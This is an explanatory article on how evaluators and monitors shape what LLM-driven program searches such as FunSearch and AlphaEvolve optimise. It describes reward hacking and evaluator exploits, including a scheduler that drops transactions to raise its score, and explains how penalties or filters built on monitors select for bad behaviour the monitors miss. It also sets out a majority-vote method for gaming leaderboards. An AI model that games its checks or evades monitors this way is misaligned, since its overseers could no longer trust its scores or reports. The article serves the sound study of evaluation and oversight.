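# How evaluators change what an automated search optimises

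## How an automated search uses its evaluator

An automated search is a computer procedure that looks for good solutions by proposing candidates, such as programs, prompts or a model's attempts at a task. An evaluator scores each candidate, and the score helps determine what the procedure proposes next. Evolutionary algorithms have worked this way for decades, using random changes to produce new candidates. More recently, researchers have had large language models (LLMs) write the changes. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that works this way, found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs.

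The people who run a search have an intended objective, such as a denser packing or a faster scheduler. A computer cannot score candidates against an intention, so they write an evaluator as a substitute. The effective objective is what the search rewards in practice, counting every use of the evaluation results. It can diverge from the intended objective because the evaluator measures the wrong thing. InfoQ (2026), reporting on AlphaEvolve's general release to Google Cloud customers, warned that the search "will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure". It can also diverge because the results end up somewhere nobody planned, such as in a prompt or a database. This is harder to notice because the scoring code looks the same as before.

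### One iteration

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the simplest of these systems to follow. One of its problems is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three vectors sum to zero modulo 3. The researchers wrote a fixed program that adds vectors one at a time, always taking the highest-priority vector that does not break this rule. The search writes only the priority function. The evaluator runs the whole program and measures the size of the resulting set.

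FunSearch starts each iteration by picking one of several separate subpopulations, or islands, and drawing two parent programs from it, favouring those that score well and those that are short. To build the prompt, it sorts the two programs by score, labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1, and adds the empty header of a version 2 at the end. The LLM, whose weights stay frozen throughout, then writes the missing function. The evaluator runs the new program on a set of inputs (several values of n, for example) and combines the scores, typically by taking the mean. As a validity check, FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or returns an invalid answer. It stores every other program in the archive with its score, and later iterations can draw on it. FunSearch also periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a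 copy of a top program from a surviving island. The published results took on the order of a million LLM samples and include a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known.

The evaluator also affects what the LLM sees. The prompt contains no scores, but its version numbers show which program did better. Program length also affects which programs have descendants, although it isn't part of the cap-set score, so the search is in effect optimising for large sets produced by short programs. This preference is probably harmless, since short programs are easier to read, but it isn't visible in the evaluator's code.

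AlphaEvolve follows the same steps (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). It draws a parent program and some further examples from the database, builds a prompt, has an LLM write a set of edits, applies them, runs the evaluator and adds the result to the database. It feeds much more of the evaluator's output back to the LLM than FunSearch does. A sample prompt for an image classifier lists the accuracy, the loss and an average score above each earlier program, including the one the LLM has to improve. The evaluator can return several metrics at once, and it can test in stages to reject weak candidates before the more demanding tests. Thousands of LLM samples are enough for AlphaEvolve, whereas FunSearch used millions.

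OpenEvolve is Asankhaya Sharma's open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve. The article that announced it, *OpenEvolve* (2025), describes a search for the best way to pack 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. The starting program put the circles in concentric rings and scored about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal arrangement reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a grid reached 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser and reached 2.634, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve. The developer helped the search past a plateau by changing the population settings and rewriting the system prompt to suggest optimisation techniques.

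A rising score of this sort does not show what improved. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems, each 100 iterations long. They note that a gain can reflect new algorithmic structure, retuned constants, a recombination of ideas the LLM already had, or overfitting to the evaluator. They also found that the line of descent from the starting program to the final best one has a median of only six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most iterations go into branches that contribute nothing to the final best program. The outcome therefore depends on a few of the evaluator's verdicts, and one bad verdict among them can matter a great deal.

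Reinforcement learning runs a similar loop over a model's weights. The model produces attempts x at a task, the evaluator gives each attempt a reward R(x), and a training step adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-reward ones more probable. Training thus pushes up the average reward over the model's own attempts. The loop doesn't need an archive because the weights store what worked. Faulty behaviour is harder to remove after reinforcement learning because it is part of the model, whereas an engineer who finds a faulty program in FunSearch's archive can delete it and its descendants without changing the frozen LLM.

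### The feedback channels

A feedback channel is a route by which evaluation results influence later candidates. Some notation helps to keep the channels apart. Let S(x) be the score of candidate x. If the search uses S only to pick parents and winners, then over many iterations it approximates

maximise S(x).

This is plain selection, and it is what most people have in mind when they say what a search optimises.

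A search can also include a monitor, a process that looks for unwanted behaviour and is not meant to be optimised. It might scan programs for forbidden system calls, or it might be an LLM that reads them for signs of cheating. Its output for a candidate x is M(x), where 0 means "nothing found" and larger numbers mean more suspicion. As long as M(x) goes to a log that nobody acts on, the search still maximises S(x), and M gives independent information about the candidates.

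Suppose that the engineers subtract the monitor's output from the score. The objective becomes

maximise S(x) − λM(x),

where λ sets the price of a violation. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the AlphaEvolve documentation, gives the same formula with w for λ, and warns that the search may do better by ignoring the penalty. The arithmetic is simple. If a violation adds 8 points to S, and M registers it as 1, then at λ = 5 the violation still earns 3 points. Google's advice is to raise the weight substantially, and at λ = 10 this violation does become a loss. But a candidate that gains the same 8 points while M reads 0 keeps all 8 at any λ. The penalty rewards good behaviour and undetected bad behaviour equally, and the same applies when developers put a monitor into the reward that trains a model.

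A filter discards whatever the monitor flags:

maximise S(x) among candidates with M(x) = 0.

Removing every candidate the monitor flags is equivalent to making the penalty's λ infinitely large, and it is less safe than it looks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates cheat, the monitor catches 45 of them, and every cheat outscores every honest candidate. The filter leaves 950 honest candidates and 5 cheats, so the winner is a cheat that the monitor missed, even though the monitor catches 90% of cheats. If the monitor had flagged candidates without removing them, it would have had a good chance of flagging the top scorer.

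Both forms are commonly used. Novikov and colleagues describe how a separate LLM can grade a property that is hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity, and how AlphaEvolve can either add the grade to the scores or discard programs that fail the criterion. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system that has a second agent inspect each candidate and keeps flagged ones out of the pool of parents. Google's own guides differ on which form to prefer. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends making correctness a hard gate, outside the reward, as the main defence against gaming. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to correct than one that passes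 none, and a pass-or-fail verdict hides this from the search. A penalty preserves that information, but a candidate can offset it by scoring well on other measures.

The prompt also affects the search, by changing which candidates are scored rather than how they are scored. New candidates come from a distribution p(x | c), where c is the LLM's prompt, so changing c changes the distribution. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, an AlphaEvolve evaluator can return written comments along with its scores, and the system automatically appends the comments to future prompts. If a comment contains a monitor's complaint about a particular line, later candidates will tend to lack that line, even though the stated objective is still S(x). Some of them will have dropped the bad behaviour, and others will have moved it somewhere else.

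The archive can have the same effect with numbers. AlphaEvolve's database borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, not just the best overall. According to Google Cloud's documentation, when an evaluator returns several named metrics, the database keeps the best program for each metric and spreads its choice of parents across them. Google Cloud states that this is "not just reporting", because every returned metric shapes the search even though a single headline score determines the reported progress.

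Consider what this does to an engineer who wants to keep an eye on suspicious system calls. She adds their number to the evaluator's output so that it will show up on a chart. Since the system treats higher as better, she follows convention and returns the number with a minus sign. From then on the database reserves a place for the program with the fewest detected calls and breeds from it. M has entered the effective objective, although she never edited the headline score and never meant to optimise anything. (If she forgets the minus sign, the database will preserve the most suspicious program it has.)

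People are the last channel. When they find a winner that exploits a flaw in the evaluator and fix that flaw, they replace S with a new score S′, and the search continues against S′. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve spent many months on this kind of work, discovering constraints they had left unstated. Such repairs usually improve the evaluator, but they also select among its flaws, leaving the ones people did not spot.

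### Goodhart's law and two ways to pick a bad winner

These problems are instances of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a useful warning, but it doesn't distinguish between selecting on noise in the evaluator and selecting on a flaw in it, which have different remedies.

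Noise alone can make a search appear to find an improvement. Suppose that all candidates have the same true value v, and that each score is v plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each score is unbiased, but the search keeps the highest one, which tends to be above v. On average, the best of 10 scores exceeds v by about 1.5σ, the best of 100 by about 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2σ. If σ is 2 points, a search through 1,000 candidates will show an average gain of more than 6 points when nothing has improved. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

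Real candidates differ in true value, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the expected genuine share of the lead is τ²/(τ² + σ²). This share is one half when candidates vary as much as the measurement does. In that case, the best of 100 candidates will appear to be about 3.5σ above average but will really be about 1.8σ above it.

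Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, cite Smith and Winkler in an argument about how researchers compare search methods. Individual runs vary, so the best score from k runs rises with k. They ran three methods 40 times each and found that the number of runs compared could change the methods' ranking. On a task of planning cheap data transfers, EvoX ranked last on the expected result of a single run and first on the best of forty. That task has a deterministic evaluator, so the best of the forty programs scores better every time it is evaluated, and the problem is judging a method by one lucky or unlucky run. A second task draws a random workload at each evaluation, so the optimiser's curse applies to the programs as well. For that task, the researchers scored each run's best program again to remove the effect of luck.

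The standard remedy for noise is to score the winner again on fresh data, since the lucky error does not repeat. Google Cloud recommends fixing the random seed so that a candidate always gets the same score, but this does not replace rescoring on fresh data. The seed generates one of many possible workloads, and some candidates happen to suit it. Those candidates get the same inflated score every time, so repeated scoring no longer reveals the luck. This is presumably why Google Cloud also recommends validating winners on a holdout, meaning data or checks whose results the search never receives.

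A flaw, by contrast, makes the evaluator give a high score every time to a candidate that does not do the task. Such a candidate is an evaluator exploit, and producing one is reward hacking, whether or not the program or model intended it. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes exploits in AlphaEvolve that arose, for instance, when the evaluator tested a condition only at separate points, although it should have held everywhere.

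More search also makes this failure worse. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits the flaw, a search through 10 candidates has a 1% chance of containing an exploit. With 100 candidates the chance is nearly 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The gain from noise grows slowly and stays within a few σ, whereas the gain from a flaw is zero until the search finds it and can then be enormous. In the study by Oved and colleagues, the additional runs also produced a program that scored more than four times any earlier result because of a gap in the validity check. The one-in-1,000 rate holds only until the first hit, because the exploit then sits at the top of the archive and serves as a parent and an example, so later candidates routinely use it.

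This behaviour predates the use of language models. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Joel Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of stories from researchers. In one, an automatic repair system called GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the evaluator tested whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

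In another of their stories, Charles Ofria was breeding small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. In the notation above, this is a filter, with M(x) as the speed gain in the test. The population sped up anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that ran their speed-enhancing code only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

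### When a coupling is silent

A coupling exists when the search's later candidates depend on the output of an evaluator or monitor. Every feedback channel creates one, and engineers build most of them on purpose, as Ofria did. Because he had written the deletion rule himself, he had an obvious place to look when the population sped up.

A coupling is silent when the people relying on the evaluator or monitor do not know about it. The mechanism can be identical to Ofria's, and it need not be hidden. Google publicly documents that every returned metric shapes the search, but the engineer who adds a metric may not have read the documentation, and the colleague who later watches the chart may not know how the number gets there. Default behaviour is a common cause, because when a system automatically forwards evaluator comments to the prompt, nobody has to decide whether to forward a monitor's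 comments too.

The readings also don't show whether the search uses M. If M falls from one generation to the next, the candidates may be behaving better, or the search may be selecting for candidates that M can't measure accurately, and the chart looks the same in both cases. Someone who knows that the search uses M will suspect the second explanation and look for a check that the search has never used, but someone who believes that M is only used for monitoring will take the drop as good news.

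## Repeated scoring on one test set

An evaluator with no flaws can still mislead a search that keeps reusing its scores. Machine-learning competitions are the clearest example. On Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, contestants predict the hidden labels of a test set. Kaggle scores every submission on one part of the set and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It keeps the scores on the other part private until the competition ends, then uses them to determine the winner. If the measure is accuracy, the public score is the correct share of public labels that the submission got right. But contestants also learn a little about those labels from each score, and over many submissions they can use this information to climb the public leaderboard without getting better at the task.

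### How random guesses reach 60%

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on such a leaderboard that needs no model and no training data. A slightly stronger version works as follows. Suppose that the public part has n = 1,000 labels, each of them 0 or 1. The attacker submits k = 100 lists of random labels, flips every label in the lists that score below half, and then submits the majority vote of all 100 lists. The expected public accuracy of this last submission is about

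Φ(√(2k/πn)) ≈ 60%,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On fresh data the majority vote is still a random guess, so its accuracy there is 50%.

To see where the formula comes from, start with one random list. It gets each label right with probability 1/2, so its accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points. Flipping every label turns a 48% list into a 52% list. After the flips, each list is therefore above 50% by however far it had strayed from 50% in either direction. A normal variable strays from its mean by √(2/π) standard deviations on average, so the average lead is

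δ = √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn) ≈ 1.26 percentage points.

Now take one hidden label and count the votes on it. Each of the k lists is right with probability 1/2 + δ, and the lists are independent because the attacker drew them separately. The number of correct votes therefore averages k/2 + kδ, which is 51.26 out of 100, with a standard deviation of about √k/2, which is 5. The majority is right if the number of correct votes exceeds 50, and 50 is 1.26/5 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations below the average. In general this distance is 2δ√k = √(2k/πn) standard deviations, so the majority is right with probability Φ(√(2k/πn)), or 60% here. (If the vote is tied, the attacker tosses a coin.)

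The expected public accuracy is 79% with 1,000 submissions and above 99% with 10,000. Picking the best random list gains much less. The optimiser's curse raises its score to about 54% with 100 lists and about 55% with 1,000.

Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, but that is enough to invalidate the usual guarantee for test sets. If someone fixes k submissions before seeing any scores, the probability that any of them has a public accuracy, measured on n labels, more than ε from its true accuracy is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For 101 submissions, 1,000 labels and a gap of 10 points, this is less than one in a million. Yet the majority vote has an expected gap of 10 points, because the attacker built it from the scores. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

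Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them. In the example, this leaves about 50 lists to vote and an expected accuracy of about 57%. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public. The public score kept improving as the number of submissions grew, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which made no difference. For n labels, the attack works as long as the rounding error is below about 1/√n, so with 1,000 labels even a leaderboard that showed only whole percentages would be vulnerable. If the scores are exact, an attacker can learn all 1,000 labels in 1,001 submissions by changing one label at a time and checking whether the score rises or falls.

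### Two ways to limit the leak

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a submission's score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best. Under the majority-vote attack, an early list sets a record near 50%. Nearly every later list then gets the same reported score whether it scored 47% or 51%, so the attacker can't tell which lists to flip.

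The proof that this works bounds how much an attacker can learn. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, so a short message can record when each improvement came and what the new score was, which is all the leaderboard has published. Few messages are that short, so the attacker can construct relatively few submissions from them, and the guarantee for fixed submissions can be applied to all of these at once. With a suitable margin, the published record stays within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true score so far. This error bound depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k/n).

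This guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 1,000 labels and 100 submissions, the theorem still permits an error of more than 30 percentage points, whatever the margin. Experiments provide better evidence for the Ladder. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin, based on how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the record holder, and attacked it with a method adapted to the Ladder. The attack gained no more than expected from the luckiest of k random lists. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, so honest contestants would have lost little.

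The guarantee also assumes that nobody combines results from several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the Ladder needs roughly M times as much test data if a contestant has M accounts. The same should apply to parallel runs of a search that share one test set and exchange results, so 20 such runs would need about 20 times as much data for the same accuracy.

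*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) takes a different approach, called a reusable holdout. The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, Thresholdout computes the average score on both sets. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus random noise, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout average is roughly the same. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, Thresholdout stops returning results.

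The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's record. Here, the answers barely depend on any one holdout example, so an analyst cannot tailor candidates to particular examples. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the holdout size n if the number of candidates that overfit the training set grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, identifies this quadratic limit as a weakness. For a realistic holdout, the constants in the proof are a bigger problem. Guaranteeing errors below 10 points for 1,000 queries, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, would require about 17 million holdout examples.

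Thresholdout did well in an experiment with much looser settings than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes unrelated to the labels. Their simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that had the strongest correlations with the labels on the training set and also passed a check on the holdout, then combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The holdout score was too high because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes. When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy. When the researchers made 20 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

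The Ladder and Thresholdout would both give an evolutionary search less information. A system such as FunSearch or AlphaEvolve chooses parents by comparing the scores of many programs. If a Ladder did all the scoring, every program below the record would get the same score, so the scores would no longer distinguish promising parents from poor ones. The Ladder is better suited to deciding when a run has produced a new best program. Thresholdout fits more easily, because the search could score programs freely on training cases and query the holdout only for those it is about to keep. The search would still have to stop when Thresholdout's budget ran out.

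### Why competitions show little overfitting

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines whether competition results are badly inflated, as the ease of exploiting ordinary leaderboards would suggest. It covers 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Contestants see their scores on the private part of the test set only after the competition ends, so that part serves as fresh data, and the gap between public and private scores measures adaptive overfitting.

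Roelofs and colleagues found very little adaptation to the public labels. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, a line fitted to public and private scores ran close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed a problem with how they had divided the data. The best submissions should be the most adapted to the public labels, so the researchers also looked at the top 10% alone. In the four largest accuracy competitions, these submissions deviated from the diagonal by at most about one percentage point. The clear exceptions elsewhere had small test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. A statistical test found more gaps than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some adaptation probably takes place, but its effect on the scores is small.

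A speech-recognition competition received 24,263 submissions for 3,171 public examples, yet private accuracy among the top submissions was, if anything, slightly higher than public accuracy. Contestants made enough submissions to have overfit the public examples. On a binary task of that size, one attacker with as many submissions could reach more than 98% public accuracy with random labels.

The difference must lie in how people use the scores. Contestants train models on real data and submit the predictions, and most of them are trying to solve the task. Blum and Hardt also suggest that an analyst who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is in effect applying the Ladder without knowing it. This analyst ignores most of the information that an attacker would exploit.

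An automated search might behave like those contestants. Its LLM usually proposes plausible programs, as a person would, and a program that solves the task better usually also scores better on fresh cases. But there are reasons to expect the search to overfit more. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, while a search can evaluate thousands of programs in one run. The search's test set may have only a few dozen cases, so it is closer to the exceptions in Roelofs and colleagues' data than to the typical competition. An archive-based search also uses every score, so it responds to small differences that a person would dismiss as noise.

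Hyperparameter optimisation, the automatic tuning of a learning algorithm's settings, is an intermediate case. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs and found at least some overtuning, its term for overfitting to the score that guides the tuning, in about 40% of them. Neural networks were more prone to it than most of the other algorithms. Automation alone evidently doesn't cause serious overfitting in most runs, but overfitting was more common here than on Kaggle, where it was nearly absent.

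Adaptive overfitting matters when the test cases represent a larger population, as they do for a scheduler, a classifier or a contest program. Some tasks have no sample of cases to overfit. If the goal is to pack 26 circles into a unit square, the evaluator measures the packing itself, so a better score means a better packing as long as the validity check is sound.

### Public and private scores in EvoTrace

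Pelleriti and colleagues measured this directly for LLM-driven program search. Their dataset, EvoTrace, released in May 2026, holds the full record of their 121 runs, including every program, prompt, score and parent. The runs cover 16 tasks, of which six are mathematical problems such as circle packing. The other ten come from ALE-Bench, a benchmark built from optimisation contests on the Japanese site AtCoder, where contestants write programs to find good solutions under a time limit. Those ten problems have private test cases that the search never uses. For each run on these problems, the researchers took every program that set a new best public score and scored it again on the private cases. They converted the results into AtCoder's performance ratings, on which top contestants reach only a few thousand points.

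They call a run aligned if both its public and its private score improved between the starting program and the final one. If the private rating fell despite a public gain, they call the run overfit, and the overfitting counts as severe if the loss exceeds 200 points. In all other runs the private rating did not move. The comparison covers four frameworks. OpenEvolve is the AlphaEvolve reimplementation described earlier, and EvoX changes its own search strategy during a run. GEPA has the LLM write down lessons from earlier attempts, and ShinkaEvolve filters out programs that are too similar to existing ones. The appendix gives these counts:

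| Framework | Problems scored | Aligned | Private loss up to 200 | Private loss over 200 | Private unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

Pelleriti and colleagues report that two of four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of the problems scored. By the counts above, three do: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). The discrepancy may come from the appendix's problem-by-problem list, which has 35 entries instead of 30. That list gives EvoX 3 of 10 and ShinkaEvolve 2 of 8, which leaves two frameworks at 30% or more. The headline figure therefore depends on how one counts a few runs. With six to ten problems per framework, a single run changes a framework's share by at least 10 percentage points.

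The sizes of the losses matter more than the share. Six of the nine overfit runs lost fewer than 70 rating points, and two of those lost only one and three points. Losses this small could easily come from chance differences between the public and private cases. The other three runs lost 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points, far too much for such differences to explain. The programs may have crashed or run out of time on some private cases, or the search may have tuned them too closely to the public cases, but re-scoring alone doesn't show which.

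On one problem, ahc024, the public score rose in one run each of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, but OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 private rating points over its starting program, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. A rising public score can therefore accompany either a gain or a loss in private rating. Two single runs are weak evidence about which framework is better, because Oved and colleagues found that individual runs of the same method vary widely. On another problem, ahc027, three of the four frameworks overfit, and Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the problem predicts overfitting better than the framework does.

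The definitions leave out a milder kind of overfitting. A run whose public score rises a lot and whose private score rises a little counts as aligned, even though most of its apparent gain was not real. The counts also don't show how much of the damage came from adaptation. A search that generated 100 programs independently and kept the best would have some gap between public and private scores from the optimiser's curse alone. Measuring how much feedback adds to that gap would require such a search as a control, with the same LLM and number of evaluations.

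### Replaying parts of a search

Pelleriti and colleagues also built EvoReplay, a software package that reconstructs a moment in a recorded run and can rerun it with one thing changed. The simplest replay changes nothing and sends the LLM the exact prompt that produced a record-setting program to collect new answers. The researchers did this ten times for each of 36 such programs. The new programs nearly always ran and passed the evaluator, but almost none had the same text as the original. The median replay scored 76% of what the original did.

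Replaying the prompt that produced a breakthrough shows whether the breakthrough was a typical or a lucky draw from p(x | c), the distribution of programs that the LLM writes for prompt c. The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible, but replays that reach 76% of the original score have not reproduced 76% of the gain, because the parent program already had a score of its own. In one example that they label a reversion to the parent, the replays still scored 96% as high as the original. A successful replay also doesn't rule out overfitting, because the prompt contains programs selected by earlier scores and the same evaluator scores the replays. If the prompt leads the LLM towards code that suits the public cases, it will do so on every replay.

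EvoReplay can also substitute another model or change the context, for instance by giving the LLM different example programs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe both options but report no separate results for them. Changing the context tests whether a gain depended on information from earlier evaluations. If the gain disappears when the high-scoring examples are removed, it relied heavily on feedback passed through the prompt. The result would be the same, however, whether those examples supplied a good algorithm or a way to exploit a quirk of the test cases. Substituting the model tests whether the idea came from one particular LLM. If several models make the same improvement from the same prompt, the prompt probably contains most of what they need, though they may have learned the same trick from similar training data.

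The last intervention keeps a program's structure and retunes only its numerical constants, such as step sizes and iteration limits. An LLM picks out up to eight constants with a plausible range for each, and a standard optimiser then tries 24 combinations. If s is the structure and θ the constants, the best score found this way is an estimate of

max over θ of f(s(θ)),

where f is the evaluator's score. Any lead that the full search has over this number is a sign that it found a better structure. Pelleriti and colleagues retuned 36 programs from the middle of runs, and 22 of them improved. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the result with the final best score of the whole run, the retuned program matched or beat it. On a problem about placing points in a triangle, a run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and retuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

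Much of what looks like discovery late in a run may therefore be the tuning of constants. In EvoTrace, changes to constants are also the most common type of edit, and about 30% of the lines a typical run adds are exact copies of lines it deleted earlier. In one run the search changed an annealing program's cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few iterations later, then deleted and restored it again.

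A gain from tuning constants is as good as any other for a mathematical construction, but it deserves more suspicion for a contest program, since constants can easily be fitted to the peculiarities of a few public cases. Tuning can also find constants that are better on every case. The retuning experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because it uses the original evaluator and so adds 24 more adaptive queries to the same test set.

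Replays, substitutions and retuning test for overfitting only when someone scores the results on fresh cases. If a contest program's rating is lower on the private cases than on the public ones, one could retune its constants on a third set and score it on the private cases again. If the rating recovered, the search had probably fitted the constants to the public cases, and the algorithm itself was sound. If the rating stayed low, the fault would more likely lie in the program's structure. The third set is necessary because private cases used for tuning could no longer test for overfitting.

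## Missing checks in systems-optimisation benchmarks

Scoring a program again on private cases shows whether the search fitted it too closely to the public ones. It doesn't reveal a missing check in the evaluator, because a program that skips the unchecked part of the task gets an undeserved score on the private cases too. Researchers have found missing checks in benchmarks for computer systems, where an evaluator typically runs each program in a simulator and measures its speed or cost.

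### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that must take effect together. Transactions that use the same data may have to wait for one another, so the order in which a database runs a batch affects how long the whole batch takes. This total time is the makespan. In one benchmark task, the search writes a program that orders the transactions, and the evaluator computes

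score = 10⁶ / (1 + makespan).

Oved and colleagues tested OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on this task. They ran each search strategy 40 times for 200 iterations, with GPT-5 mini writing the programs. The evaluator tests a program on three workloads of 100 transactions each. Its validity check confirms that no transaction appears twice in a schedule, but not that every transaction appears.

AdaEvolve's best program schedules only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. This reduces the makespan to 46 and gives a score of 10⁶/47 ≈ 21,277. The best program that schedules all 300 transactions came from EvoX, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 10⁶/228 ≈ 4,386.

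| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan of the best program | Transactions it schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

An empty schedule would have a makespan of 0 and score 1,000,000 by the same formula. It contains no repeats, so it should pass the check, much as GenProg's empty list passed the sorting test. None of the three best programs returns an empty schedule, perhaps because another part of the evaluator fails on one.

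A search can also reach this exploit gradually. Dropping any transaction that shortens the makespan raises the score, and each further reduction adds more than the last. Cutting the makespan from 227 to 226 adds 19 points, while cutting it from 46 to 45 adds more than 460. Once a program begins to drop transactions, its descendants will therefore tend to drop more.

OpenEvolve's best program is an example of the early stage. It schedules every transaction in two of the workloads but drops about 45 of the 100 in the third. Its score of 4,973 is only 13% above that of the best complete schedule, which is plausible for a real improvement. But the program schedules 15% fewer transactions, and its makespan is only 12% shorter. If its makespan grew in proportion to the number of transactions, scheduling all 300 would take about 235 time units and score about 4,230, which is worse than EvoX's best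 program. This estimate is rough because the makespan depends on which transactions conflict. Most researchers would look at the code if they saw a score of 21,277, but many would have accepted 4,973 as a new record.

Both exploits survived when Oved and colleagues scored each run's best program again, because leaving out transactions shortens the makespan on any workload.

### How many runs it takes to find the exploit

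Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction exploit. If a researcher had done only k of these runs, chosen at random, the probability of seeing it at least once would have been

P(k) = 1 − (40 − k)(39 − k) / (40 × 39).

The fraction is the probability that both exploit runs fall outside the sample. P(k) is 5% for one run, 15% for three and 44% for ten, and it first exceeds 50% at twelve. A study with three runs, more than many papers in this field report, would have missed the exploit 85% of the time.

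Earlier results on the task are consistent with this. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three search frameworks on ten systems problems, with two LLMs and three runs per combination. On transaction scheduling, the six averages ranged from 3,616 to 4,239, compared with 2,725 for the best human-designed algorithm. A single score of 21,277 would have raised a three-run average above 7,000, so none of the 18 runs can have found the extreme exploit. All six averages are also below EvoX's 4,386, so complete schedules could have produced them, and the scores gave no sign of a gap in the evaluator. However, the paper describes larger workloads than Oved and colleagues do, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.

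The 5% rate is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in 40 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.6% to 17%, so the chance that at least one of three new AdaEvolve runs would find the exploit could be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

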